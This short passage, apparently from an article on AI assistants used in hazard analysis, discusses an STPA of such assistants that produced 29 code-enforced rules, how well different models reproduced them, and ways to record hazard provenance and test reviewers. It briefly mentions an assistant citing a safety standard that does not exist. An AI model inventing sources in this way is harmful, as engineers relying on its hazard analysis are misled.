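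A team can also analyse the AI assistant it uses for hazard analysis, which might cite a safety standard that does not exist or leave no record of how a prompt led to a requirement. A July 2026 STPA of such assistants produced 29 rules, each tied to a point in the code that enforces it. Two strong models given the tool's design produced 26 of the 29 rules, while a weaker pair produced 15. This suggests that the choice of model matters, but agreement with the tool's own list does not show that the rules improve hazard analyses.

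A record of who or what suggested each hazard would still be useful, because a finished table looks the same whether an engineer thought hard about it or only corrected the spelling. The invoice firm could also test its reviewers by removing five known hazards from an AI's draft, including the shared supplier list, and counting how many the reviewers put back.
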